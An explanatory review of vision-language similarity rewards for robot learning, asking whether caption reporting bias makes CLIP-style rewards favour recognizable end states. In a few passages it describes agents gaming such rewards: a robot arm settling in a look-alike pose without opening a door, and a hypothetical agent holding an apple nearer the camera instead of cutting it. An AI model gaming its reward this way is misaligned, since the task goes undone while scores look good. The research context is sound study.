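# Image-text similarity rewards and their bias toward recognizable end states

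## How a caption becomes a reward, and what is claimed about it

An image-text similarity reward trains a robot or other learning agent by measuring how closely a picture of what the agent is doing matches a sentence describing the task. For example, a simulated robot arm in front of a closed door might be given the instruction "Open a door with a revolving joint." After each small movement, a camera takes a picture, a neural network trained on captioned images scores how well the picture matches the instruction, and the arm receives that score as its reward. Engineers don't have to write a formula for the angle of the hinge or the distance from gripper to handle. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, tried this in Meta-World, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Their arm learned to move to where the gripper would end up after opening the door, but it never touched the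 handle and the door stayed shut.

One possible explanation is that people who caption photographs describe finished situations, such as an open door, and have little reason to describe a hand moving toward the handle. A network trained on such captions would then respond to the finished situation, or to something that looks like it, and provide little guidance on how to get there. Whether this explanation is right depends on how the network was trained and how the reward uses its output.

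In reinforcement learning, at each time step the environment is in some state (the joint angles of the arm, the position of the door). The agent takes an action (a small motor command), the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to a time limit. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

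A sparse reward is given only on success or at the end of an episode, while a dense reward is given at every step. Fu and colleagues gave their Meta-World tasks a sparse task reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. An arm that starts out moving at random may never open the door by luck, and then a sparse reward stays at zero and the robot has nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore add intermediate rewards, a practice known as reward shaping, but this takes work for each new task and often requires measurements that a real robot lacks. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of lifting an object, where the natural reward is the object's height, which a camera does not supply directly. A similarity reward is meant to provide a number at every step using only a one-sentence description of the task.

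### Contrastive training

Most similarity rewards rest on CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. CLIP is a vision-language model (VLM), a model that processes both images and text. More narrowly it is a contrastive model: it has one encoder for images and a separate one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The usual measure of agreement between two such vectors is their cosine similarity:

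cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the vectors component by component and adds up the results. Dividing it by the two vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions and lies between −1 and 1. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of components, but this example uses three. The text encoder turns "an open door" into g = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has length 1, and the image encoder turns a photograph of an open door into (4.8, 6.0, 6.4), which has length 10. The dot product is 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.6 × 6.0 = 7.44, so the cosine similarity is 7.44 / 10 = 0.744. Dividing the photograph's vector by its length first gives (0.48, 0.60, 0.64), and the dot product of that vector with g is also 0.744.

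In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words that went with an image, but this was slow. They switched to what they thought might be an easier task, predicting which text as a whole goes with which image. Each training step encodes a batch of N images and their N texts (N was 32,768) and fills an N × N table with the cosine similarity of every image to every text. The N true pairs are on the diagonal, and the other N² − N entries are mismatches. The whole table is multiplied by a learned factor, capped at 100. A softmax then turns each row into probabilities over texts for a given image, and each column into probabilities over images for a given text. The loss is small when the true pairs get nearly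 all the probability in both directions.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose an image has similarity 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with a single rival. Multiplied by a scale factor of 100, these become 30 and 20, and the softmax gives the right caption a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), above 99.99 percent. Similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 give exactly the same probability and the same loss. The loss therefore does not push the model to make 0.80 mean "nearly done" and 0.30 mean "barely started", and once the right caption leads by 0.10, the loss can hardly fall any further.

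CLIP's loss also trains it to pick the right image for a given text, which is similar to what a reward does when it compares successive camera frames with one fixed sentence. But the competing images in training are unrelated pictures from across the internet, while those in an episode are frames from the same camera, showing the same arm and door with a few centimetres of movement between them. A batch of web images will seldom contain the same door at 20 degrees and at 50 degrees, with texts that distinguish the two. Without such pairs, no term in the loss pushes the 50-degree picture closer to "an open door" than the 20-degree one.

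No term in CLIP's training objective prevents a graded score either. One could emerge as a by-product, since a door open at 50 degrees looks more like the usual picture of an open door than a shut one does. Ziakas and Russo (2025), who build a progress estimator on top of CLIP in *VITA*, expect that images closer in meaning to completion of the goal should tend to lie closer to its description. CLIP was never fitted to measure distance to a goal, but its similarities may still track that distance, and finding out whether they do requires measurement.

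*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes another method, which compares the current image with a set of goal sentences, applies a softmax across them, and gives a reward of 1 if the probability of the intended goal exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is closer to CLIP's training task, which also involved choosing among texts, but the binary reward loses any gradation below the threshold.

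### VLM-RM: one frame, one sentence

The simplest dense version comes from Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They call their method VLM-RM, for vision-language model as reward model, and its basic reward is the bare cosine:

R(s) = cos(CLIP_text(l), CLIP_image(ψ(s)))

Here s is the state, ψ(s) is the camera image of it, and l is the goal prompt, the sentence describing the desired state. In practice the agent acts for a while, a buffer stores the images, and CLIP scores them in batches, encoding the goal prompt only once. A standard learning algorithm then uses the scores as it would any other reward.

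The formula takes a single frame, so the reward depends only on how things look now, not on what happened earlier. The prompts all describe situations rather than movements, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" or, for a toy problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, "a car at the peak of the mountain, next to the yellow flag". Rocamonde and colleagues use only tasks of this kind because they are the easiest to specify with an image-text model. Because the reward arrives at every step, an agent that reaches a high-scoring pose and stays there keeps receiving reward. This works very well for kneeling, but less well for opening a door if some image with the door shut also scores high.

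Like CLIP-based rewards, *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) phrases goals as end states, meaning the visible situation once a task is done. It uses "The cabinet drawer is fully open" rather than "Open the drawer by pulling the handle". The reason came from a different kind of system, in which a generative VLM describes the scene in text and a second model compares the description with the goal. When goals were phrased as commands, the descriptions repeated the command's wording before the robot had done anything, which inflated the score. This problem cannot arise in the same form with CLIP, which generates no text.

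A raw cosine also responds to much that has nothing to do with the task, such as the background and the colour of the floor. Rocamonde and colleagues offer an optional correction that they call goal-baseline regularization. It needs a second sentence, the baseline prompt, which describes the scene in its default state: "a humanoid robot" to go with "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let g, b and s be the vectors of the goal prompt, the baseline prompt and the current image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the straight line through b and g. The corrected reward is

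R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L closest to s, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the projection drops out. What remains is 1 − ½‖s − g‖², which for vectors of length 1 equals the plain dot product s · g, so this is the ordinary cosine reward again. At α = 1 only the position along L counts.

The values in between are easier to understand after splitting the gap between image and goal into two parts. Write a for the gap measured along the line L and c for the gap at right angles to it. The formula then reduces to

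R(s) = 1 − ½ (a² + (1 − α)² c²)

The difference between image and goal along the line counts in full whatever the value of α, while every other difference is multiplied by 1 − α before squaring.

This can help in the earlier example, where "an open door" has the vector g = (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the baseline prompt "a door" has the vector b = (0.8, −0.6, 0), the two vectors differ only in the second component, so L runs along that axis. The first component represents what the prompts share, and the third represents everything neither prompt mentions. The two images to compare are the earlier open door, photographed in a cluttered room, and a closed door against a plain wall.

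| Image | Vector | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door, cluttered room | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.744 | 0.936 | 1.000 |
| Closed door, plain wall | (0.96, 0, 0.28) | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.820 |

Under plain cosine similarity, the picture of the closed door scores higher because the clutter in the open-door picture makes it less similar to the sentence. The open-door picture scores higher when regularization is applied.

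The direction from "a door" to "an open door" may not contain everything relevant, and at α = 1 projection removes whatever lies off it. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge this and treat α as a parameter to tune; most intermediate values did better than either extreme. Projection can remove variation unrelated to the task, but no choice of α can supply information about stages that the image vector lacks. Both ends of the line are sentences, and the image encoder alone determines where a half-open door falls between them. If it gives every picture of a door that is not fully open a second component of 0, the reward at α = 1 stays at 0.820 until the door is open.

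Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues use a related correction that replaces the baseline sentence with an image. Their score is 0.7 times the current image's similarity to the goal sentence, minus 0.3 times its similarity to the first image of the episode. The subtraction favours moving away from the starting situation in any direction. They use this score in a scheme in the style of potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score.

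### RoboCLIP: one video, one number at the end

RoboCLIP, the method of Sontakke and colleagues, appeared in the same month as VLM-RM, and the two often turn up side by side in lists of related work. The resemblance is smaller than the name suggests, since the standard version of RoboCLIP does not contain CLIP. Its encoder is S3D, a network that takes in short videos. Sontakke and colleagues record an episode of 128 steps, thin it out to 32 frames to match the length of the clips S3D learned from, crop the frames, and encode the whole sequence as a single vector z_v. The task specification becomes a vector z_d in the same space. It can be a sentence, such as "robot closing green drawer", or a video of someone or something performing the task. The reward is

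r(t) = 0 for every step before the last
r(T) = z_d · z_v at the last step T

RoboCLIP's reward is a dot product that is not divided by the vectors' lengths, so a longer vector in the same direction gives a larger reward. The training objective for this version of S3D also used unnormalized dot products.

S3D's training data differ from CLIP's in ways that matter for any explanation based on captions. Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*, trained S3D on HowTo100M, which contains more than 100 million clips from instructional videos on YouTube. Each clip lasts 3.2 seconds and is paired with up to 16 words of the speaker's narration, transcribed by speech recognition. The narration was not written to describe a picture, though it is often about the step in progress. In the paper's example, a person says "sanding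 down" while sanding wood. But people also announce a step before doing it or comment on it afterwards, and Miech and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the clips do not match their words. Their training method therefore treats several narrations from around the same moment as possible matches and lets the network weight the ones that fit.

This model also handles text crudely. It converts each word to a vector separately, then keeps the largest value of each component across all the words. This discards word order, so "put the box in the drawer" and "put the drawer in the box" receive the same vector.

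RoboCLIP deliberately gives no step-by-step signal. However well S3D distinguishes the stages of a task, the reward is zero until the end of the episode, when the arm receives a score for how well the whole video matched. A successful RoboCLIP policy is therefore evidence that a whole-episode score can guide learning, but neither success nor failure shows whether similarity scores rise as a task advances.

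In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) put VLM-RM and RoboCLIP in different families for a similar reason. They sort methods by what the output represents, with VLM-RM under absolute progress (how far along is the task?) and RoboCLIP under outcome (is the task done?). The survey describes both as early reward models, which took their scores from pretrained models without modifying them. Many recent reward models learn from robot data that includes failures and partial completions. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard a CLIP-style score as a "semantic prior", a rough indication of relevance, rather than a calibrated measure of progress. That is a reasonable summary of how the field now treats these scores, though it doesn't explain why they behave as they do.

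The question is of some interest beyond robotics. In *VLM-RM*, an account of the method written for the research organisation FAR.AI, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) present the method as a toy model of alignment schemes in which one pretrained model oversees another. If the overseer's training data leaves systematic gaps in its judgment, it matters where those gaps are.

### The claim in four parts

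The explanation sketched for the door runs together several statements that could be true or false separately.

1. Similarity scores are high at prototypical end states, that is, at finished situations that look like the typical picture people would attach to the description.
2. Between the start and the end state, the scores are flat or erratic.
3. The scores depend on the scene looking like an ordinary photograph.
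4. The cause lies in what captions describe: they leave out intermediate stages, and so the reward does too.

Whether scores are high at end states is a matter for tests of frozen models, meaning models used as they are, on images that people have labelled as showing the goal or not. Rocamonde and colleagues did this for their humanoid, and it is worth knowing what their measure can detect. They used the EPIC distance, a standard way of comparing two reward functions without training a policy. For tasks where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, they prove that it depends only on the correlation

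ρ = (σ_true / σ_CLIP) × (mean CLIP score in goal states − mean CLIP score in all other states)

where σ is the standard deviation of each reward over the test images. All the non-goal states, from barely started to almost done, go into one average. A score that climbed smoothly toward the goal and a score that jumped about on the way would receive the same mark if their means and their spread were equal. A good EPIC distance therefore supports the statement about end states and is nearly silent about the path to them. The door case adds a complication. There the arm settled in what one may call a look-alike state, one that resembles the end state to the model although the task is not done. High scores at true end states are of limited use if look-alikes score as high.

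The natural way to check the score along the path is to plot a reward curve, which shows the score of each frame in one attempt. Fu and colleagues plotted one for an expert pressing a button and found that it reflected some aspects of the task but did not line up well with progress. Researchers summarise many such curves with the value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the frames' scores and their order in time. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass this test, whether or not the robot achieves anything. This is less of a concern for a single-frame CLIP score, which is computed without information about when the frame occurred, but such a score could still pass by responding to something that happens to change steadily, such as the arm moving across the picture. A low VOC on successful demonstrations is more informative, because it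 means the score did not follow even the order of events.

A low score on this test can have two causes, and only one involves captions. The first is that different stages of a task can look alike. Ziakas and Russo observe that similarity rewards lack the context to tell such moments apart, as in folding and unfolding a shirt. A half-folded shirt looks the same in both cases, so any reward that depends on a single frame must give both the same value, however good the encoder and however rich its captions. The second cause, which the caption hypothesis concerns, is that the encoder fails to separate stages that do look different. The evidence for this may well vary by task. Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues found that their CLIP-based score rose steadily for large visible changes, such as a drawer opening, and was noisier when the objects were small in the frame.

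One way to test the dependence on photographic appearance is to keep the task and change how it looks. Rocamonde and colleagues did this with the car on the hill. In the standard version, a bare line drawing, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was poorly shaped elsewhere. With realistic textures and goal-baseline regularization together, it sloped up toward the summit. They conjecture that such rewards work better the closer a scene is to the model's training images. The result fits that conjecture. It also casts doubt on the idea that scores are necessarily erratic between start and goal, since the car's intermediate positions had no more captions after the change than before.

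Correlational evidence on appearance is harder to interpret. *TRACE* (2026) reports a test in which CLIP matched people's descriptions to one of twelve tangrams, black silhouettes assembled from simple shapes. CLIP ranked the right one first in 17.76 percent of trials, compared with about 77 percent for people and about 8 percent for guessing. The silhouettes look nothing like photographs, but the descriptions were also odd ("spy guy walking with a flag"), so it is unclear how much of the shortfall was due to the pictures.

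The causal statement about captions is the hardest to test because several other explanations predict much the same curves. Fu and colleagues attribute their inaccurate rewards to domain shift, the difference between the images a model learned from and the simulated scenes it has to judge. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the geometry is a problem, because a single cosine between two unit vectors cannot accurately represent which attribute belongs to which object, where things are in relation to each other, or negation. If that is right, CLIP would still have difficulty with "the gripper is on the handle" even if the web were full of captions about grippers on handles. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute their own failures to the limited capability of current models, and expect larger ones to overcome most of them.

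Counting what captions mention can show whether they omit intermediate stages. Linguists and computer scientists call the gap between how often things occur and how often people mention them reporting bias. Such counts cannot show that the omission causes the reward's behaviour. The best evidence on that question comes from attempted repairs that change one thing at a time. If new captions that describe intermediate stages improve the curves while the architecture and images stay the same, that supports the caption hypothesis. Getting the same improvement with the old captions, by changing the textures or the similarity function or by adding a few past frames, would be evidence against it. S3D offers a rough natural comparison because its text comes from people talking through a process, but using it would require scoring partial videos, which the RoboCLIP reward never does.

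Liang and colleagues note that a trained policy's performance reflects the reward model, the learning algorithm and the control system together. An agent may succeed with a poor reward because the task is easy to complete by chance, or fail with a decent one because it explored badly. In one ablation, Sontakke and colleagues replaced S3D with ordinary CLIP and compared only the last frame of each episode with the task sentence. The agent learned nothing useful. The researchers suspect that a still image carries too little information about motion and completion, but the agent would also have failed if CLIP did not recognize the end state in a simulated scene, or if the arm never reached an end state that CLIP could recognize.

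## What image captions say and leave out

The caption hypothesis begins with a claim about how people write, which researchers can check by reading captions, without a robot. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) illustrate reporting bias with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Won the race" occurred more than six times as often as "lost the race", though most races have at least as many losers as winners. Four phrases for taking part, such as "entered the race", together occurred about a third as often as "won the race".

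A common explanation for such gaps comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that people in conversation generally try to cooperate. He set out four maxims for doing so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists as Quantity (be as informative as required), Quality (convey only what you believe and can justify), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) apply these maxims to a picture of a boy throwing a ball. A caption writer following Quantity would tend to leave out that the ball will fall afterwards, because readers already know that. A writer following Quality would also tend to leave out what happened before the throw, because describing it would often require guessing.

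Kamath and colleagues explain that captions rarely give exact numbers because "a group of cats" serves most purposes as well as "six cats" and doesn't require counting. The same reasoning extends to how far along an action is, though they do not discuss that case. Someone captioning a door open at 50 degrees could estimate the angle, but this takes effort and few readers would have any use for it.

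Grice's maxims can also predict nearly the opposite. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, point out that people who read a web caption usually see the picture too, so an informative writer should add what the picture does not show. They report that 67 of a sample of 100 captions from the photo site Flickr contained such information, for instance the names of people or places. One of their examples, from a railway station, mentions that the travellers were on their way to a store in Chicago, which is information about what comes next. Critics of Grice similarly object that his theory can be used to "work out" implied meanings nobody intends as easily as real ones. Finding out what captions contain therefore requires counting examples rather than reasoning from the maxims.

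### How often captions mention time

Kamath and colleagues searched several training sets for keywords connected with spatial relations, counting, negation and time. For each category in each set, they read 100 matches, checked how many expressed the relevant information about something visible in the image, and scaled down the raw counts accordingly. LAION-2B contains about two billion web images, captioned with the alt text that website authors attach to them. About 0.9 percent of these captions contained a keyword for time, and an estimated 0.2 percent of the captions used one in the relevant sense. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 percent. In COCO, a set of photographs captioned by paid workers, the estimate for time was 0.1 percent.

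The LAION figure matters more for rewards because OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on that collection. The COCO figure partly reflects the instructions given to caption writers. The form reproduced in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) told workers not to describe things that might have happened in the future or past. Writers of web alt text also seldom mentioned time, even though they had no such instruction.

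These percentages are limited evidence for two reasons. First, 0.2 percent of two billion captions is still around four million. Kamath and colleagues reply that a model cannot easily generalize from them, because "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, whereas black shoes and a black horse share a colour. Second, their only keywords for time were "before" and "after", so the search would have missed captions such as "a half-open door" and "a man reaching for the handle", which describe stages of an action without using either word. The count measures how rarely captions relate a picture to an earlier or later event, and is only indirect evidence about how rarely they describe partial progress.

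Kamath and colleagues investigated why such content is rare by having online workers caption 100 random COCO images under four sets of instructions: those used for COCO, those used for the training data of two generative models, and a new set that asked for all four kinds of information. Captions had to contain at least eight words, with no upper limit. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind of information.

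| Instructions | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo (used for Molmo) | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New, asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

When people were asked to mention time, the share of captions that did so rose from 2 percent to 44 percent on the same images. This suggests that they had been leaving it out by habit, rather than because they couldn't see it or put it into words. The COCO instructions forbid remarks about the past and future, so LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo offer a cleaner comparison. Their instructions asked for counts and positions but not for time, and the workers who followed them mentioned time in 0 and 1 percent of captions.

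Longer captions did not help either. When Kamath and colleagues collected 50 captions of at least 50 words each, half included counting and none mentioned time, although the COCO prohibition applied here too. Nobody asked the workers to write how far along an action was, though they could presumably have done so for a door.

A trained model may still have information that its training text rarely states. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models partly make up for what people leave unsaid by generalizing to common but seldom mentioned actions, though they also overestimate the likelihood of very rare ones. Kamath and colleagues, however, found that contrastive models were close to chance at telling "before" from "after" and did not improve with scale.

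Kamath and colleagues also noticed that when such words do appear in captions, they tend to come after the most salient content. In a caption like "two teams on a field before a game", the teams and the field may be enough to pick out the right image from the batch. The contrastive loss then does little to train the model to use the rest of the caption. Adding a few words about stages to existing captions might therefore have little effect on its own.

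### Activities and states rather than outcomes

Verb counts suggest that the explanation of the unopened door was not quite right to assume that people caption finished situations. *“Caption” as a Coherence Relation* (Alikhani and Stone, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of description. Telic descriptions cover events that reach a definite endpoint, such as winning or running a 5K. Atelic descriptions cover processes that could continue indefinitely, such as running or waiting. Stative descriptions cover conditions, such as names being etched on a wall.

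Together with a linguistics student, they labelled 500 sentences from each of several collections. Only about 6 percent of sentences were telic in COCO and Flickr30K, both captioned by paid workers. The share was about 25 percent in alt text from the web, and about 60 percent in both recipes and a balanced corpus of American English.

Alikhani and Stone's explanation is that a viewer can tell from a single moment that somebody is running, but has to see a race end to tell that somebody has run it. Seventeen verbs, including "sitting", "standing", "wearing" and "holding", made up 40 percent of the verbs in COCO, compared with 6 percent in the balanced corpus. Nearly all 17 describe sustained activities with a distinctive pose.

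Caption writers, then, name whatever condition or activity is visible at one instant, and do not especially favour outcomes. An image can show "an open door", which is a condition, or "a humanoid robot kneeling", which is a pose, but not that someone has just opened the door. The caption hypothesis still holds in a somewhat different form, because descriptions of ongoing activity also leave out how far it has progressed. "A woman is running" is as true in the first minute of a race as in the last. If a reward used "a robot opening a door" as its prompt, the best match might well be a picture of the arm in mid-movement, and the reward might not favour a nearly open door over a nearly closed one.

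The gap between 6 percent in COCO and 25 percent in web alt text suggests that COCO is a poor stand-in for the data behind CLIP. Alt text includes more accounts of events as they happen, such as "Actor and guest arrive at the premiere." The instructions given to writers also affect the percentage. When workers turned five photographs into a short story, 22 percent of the sentences were telic. For one photograph, the description was "A black frisbee is sitting on top of a roof", while the storyteller wrote "A discus got stuck up on the roof."

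Caption writers in other languages also favor what is in progress. In *Zero-shot Cross-Linguistic Learning of Event Semantics*, Alikhani, Kober and colleagues (2022) collected captions for 500 COCO images in each of six languages: Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Russian and Turkish. Between 1 percent (Arabic) and 22 percent (Russian) of the caption verbs were telic, compared with 28 to 53 percent in Wikipedia sentences. In all six languages, people described what was going on rather than how it began or would end. But the workers followed translated COCO guidelines, so the agreement between languages may partly result from the shared instructions. Caption guidelines commonly restrict what writers describe. For example, the STAIR-Captions guidelines, quoted in *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024), limited writers to what was happening and displayed in the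 image.

### Which moments people photograph

Reporting bias in captions concerns what people write about a picture that already exists. Photographer bias concerns which pictures they take and post in the first place. The number of training examples that name a given stage of a task depends on both:

examples naming the stage = photographs showing the stage × share of their captions that name it

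If only two captions in a collection mention a half-open door, the collection might still contain a thousand photographs of half-open doors, nearly all captioned "a door", or it might contain only those two. New captions could supply the missing stages in the first case, but in the second somebody has to collect new pictures.

Researchers have measured what share of the objects in a picture its captions mention by comparing the captions with a separate list of the picture's contents. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports that, in 500 densely labelled images, a caption mentioned on average 2.7 of about 8 main objects. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) made a similar comparison using COCO's object labels and found that captions mentioned the most under-reported object roughly half as often as it appeared. Measuring how often captions mention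 the stage of a task would require labels for how far along each pictured action is, which neither comparison had.

Research on which pictures people choose has mostly dealt with viewpoint. In 1981, Palmer, Rosch and Chase studied canonical views, the angles from which people prefer to see familiar objects. *What object attributes determine canonical views?* (Blanz, Tarr and colleagues, 1996) summarizes their four experiments. Participants ranked photographs of 15 objects taken from 12 angles, described their mental images of the objects, photographed them from the angle they liked best, and named them as quickly as they could. They consistently preferred views such as the three-quarter view, which shows several sides of an object, and named objects faster the closer the view was to the preferred one.

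Blanz and colleagues then let 64 people rotate three-dimensional models on a screen and choose the view that would give customers the best impression in a brochure. The choices clustered around a few angles, again mostly oblique ones. In *Learning About Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss (2012) looked up objects from psychological experiments in internet search engines and found that the most common view in the results was the one people had preferred in the laboratory.

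This evidence is most relevant to whether similarity scores depend on a scene looking like an ordinary photograph. A camera fixed above a robot arm may show a drawer from an angle that people rarely choose, and the encoder will have been trained on fewer such pictures, whatever stage of the task they show. The evidence is much less relevant to which moments people photograph. Someone making a brochure would presumably pick a picture of the finished cake over one of the half-mixed batter, but none of these experiments tested that preference.

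Evidence about moments is thin and mixed. Alikhani and Stone argue that pictures of goal-directed events exist and only the descriptions are missing. They note that phrases such as "saw them build" and "saw them draw" are common enough in Google's phrase counts to show that people watch and write about these events. Yet "draw" occurs only about twice per million words in COCO, compared with 168 times in the balanced corpus. They reasonably doubt that people would often watch and describe an event but rarely photograph it, though their evidence comes from counts of words rather than pictures.

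Kamath and colleagues found that larger numbers are scarce in captions partly because fewer images contain more than two of the same object. They call for research on bias in the images themselves. None of these studies compares how often web photographs show end states and intermediate stages, so that part of the caption hypothesis remains unmeasured.

### Narrated video

The instructional videos from which RoboCLIP's encoder learned should suffer less from both biases. A camera that runs throughout a task records the middle as well as the end, unless an editor cuts the middle out. People usually write alt text to identify a picture, but a narrator explaining how to replace a tap is telling the viewer what to do next, so the maxims of Quantity and Relation require mentioning the steps.

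Of the texts counted here, Alikhani and Stone's recipes are the closest to the speech in videos. Their high share of telic verbs fits this expectation, as does the example "Lower peaches into boiling water and simmer until skins loosen", which gives both an action and a visible sign that it is finished. Written recipes are still only a rough substitute for speech, which Miech and colleagues found often doesn't match what is on screen at that moment.

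Narration also tends to divide a task into steps without describing how far along each step is. In a cooking video, narrators use different words for peeling and boiling, but "open the drawer" may cover the drawer's whole movement. Many robot tasks consist of only one such step. An encoder trained on narration could learn to distinguish peeling from boiling without encountering any words for a half-open drawer. RoboCLIP's text encoder also ignores word order, so it cannot use a narrator's explanation of which step comes first.

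## Tests of whether the encoders can tell one stage of a task from another

An encoder might distinguish the stages of a task even if its training captions rarely mention them. A sliced apple looks different from a whole one, and some web captions mention slices. The direct test is to give a frozen model pictures labelled by stage and check whether its scores separate the stages, with no agent involved.

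### Recognizing an object and recognizing its state

Newman, Wang and colleagues (2024) built the ChangeIt-Frames test set in *Do Pre-trained Vision-Language Models Encode Object States?* They extracted 25,735 still images from 650 instructional videos, covering 44 kinds of object in 96 states, such as "whole apple" and "fried bacon". For each image, a model had to pick the correct description from ten. A contrastive model picks the description with the highest cosine similarity to the image. If the image shows a whole apple and the model picks "cut apple", it gets credit for the object but not the state.

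In the standard version, some of the wrong descriptions were of the same object in other states, and the rest were of other objects. A harder version added distractors, close alternatives such as "an apple that is cut" or "an apple that is peeled" for a picture of a whole apple. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models trained on images and text.

| Model | Object | State | State, with distractors |
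|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92 | 61 | 41 |
| OpenCLIP | 91 | 60 | 37 |
| ALIGN | 91 | 62 | 40 |
| FLAVA | 97 | 63 | 56 |

Each object has only about two states, so a model that recognized the object 92 percent of the time and then guessed its state at random would score about 45 percent. The 10 percent expected from guessing among all ten descriptions is therefore too low a baseline for states. CLIP scored 61 percent, which is better than 45 percent but not by much.

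The distractor scores are harder to interpret. One distractor for a picture of melted chocolate was "chocolate that is not melted", and Kamath and colleagues found that CLIP models tend to ignore the word "not". Some of the drop from 61 to 41 percent may therefore reflect trouble with negation rather than with recognizing an object's state. A reward based on the prompt "melted chocolate" would not have that problem.

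Newman and colleagues suspected that CLIP encodes an object's state but doesn't link it to the right object. To check, they cropped 1,736 images to the object in question, which made almost no difference to accuracy on object states (65.5 percent before cropping and 64.2 percent after, in the standard version). Cropping did help on a separate test with coloured shapes, where the model must distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. Accuracy there rose from at most 31 percent to at least about 94 percent. Confusion between objects therefore explains little of CLIP's failure on object states.

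SigLIP, a newer contrastive model, did better on the same uncropped images, scoring 79 percent in the standard version and 57 percent with distractors. Scores varied widely among generative models, which answer in words. One version of LLaVA-NeXT scored 77 percent in the standard version and 66 percent with distractors, while PaliGemma scored 72 and 24 percent.

In all these tests, the model picks which of several sentences best fits one picture. A reward instead compares how well several pictures fit one sentence, and a model can do this well even if it fails the tests. Suppose "whole apple" scores 0.30 on a picture of a whole apple and 0.28 on a picture of slices, while "sliced apple" scores 0.25 on the whole apple and 0.27 on the slices. The model gets the slices wrong because "whole apple" scores higher on both pictures. But "sliced apple" still scores higher on the slices than on the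 whole apple, as a reward requires.

Conversely, a model may choose the right sentence for each picture even though the whole apple scores higher than the slices on "sliced apple". This can happen if the whole apple scores higher with every sentence about apples. The test also does not measure how the score changes between states. A model could get every answer right even if its score stayed flat until the last cut and then jumped.

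### Rewarding "sliced apple" while an apple is being cut

To find out why the models failed, Newman and colleagues plotted CLIP's text vectors with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The descriptions clustered by object rather than by state, and descriptions of the same object in different states had very similar vectors.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect a reward. Let "sliced apple" have the vector (0.96, 0.28, 0) and "whole apple" the vector (0.96, −0.28, 0). The first component represents the apple, the second represents whether it is sliced or whole, and the third represents everything else in the picture. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.84. The table gives scores for three frames from a video of someone cutting an apple.

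| Frame | Vector | "Sliced apple" | "Whole apple" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole apple on a board | (0.60, −0.20, 0.77) | 0.520 | 0.632 | −0.112 |
| Half-cut apple, partly hidden by a hand and knife | (0.45, 0.05, 0.89) | 0.446 | 0.418 | 0.028 |
| Slices on the board | (0.55, 0.20, 0.81) | 0.584 | 0.472 | 0.112 |

The score for "sliced apple" falls before it rises. Most of the prompt's vector represents the apple, so hiding part of the apple lowers the score more than the first cuts raise it. An agent could also raise its score without cutting anything. If it held the whole apple closer to the camera and the first component rose from 0.60 to 0.67, with the second unchanged, the score would be 0.587, slightly higher than the score for the finished slices.

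The difference between the two scores rises steadily because the subtraction cancels what the prompts share. Goal-baseline regularization, which Rocamonde and colleagues proposed, works on the same principle if "whole apple" is the baseline prompt. But it can help only if the image encoder's output changes as the apple is cut, which in this example means a change in the second component.

Newman and colleagues mapped CLIP's image vectors for bacon in two dimensions and found that pictures of its two opposite states did not separate clearly. Cropping a picture also moved its vector more than the change of state did. But a two-dimensional map can miss small, consistent differences, and CLIP could hardly have reached 61 percent if its vectors contained no information about states.

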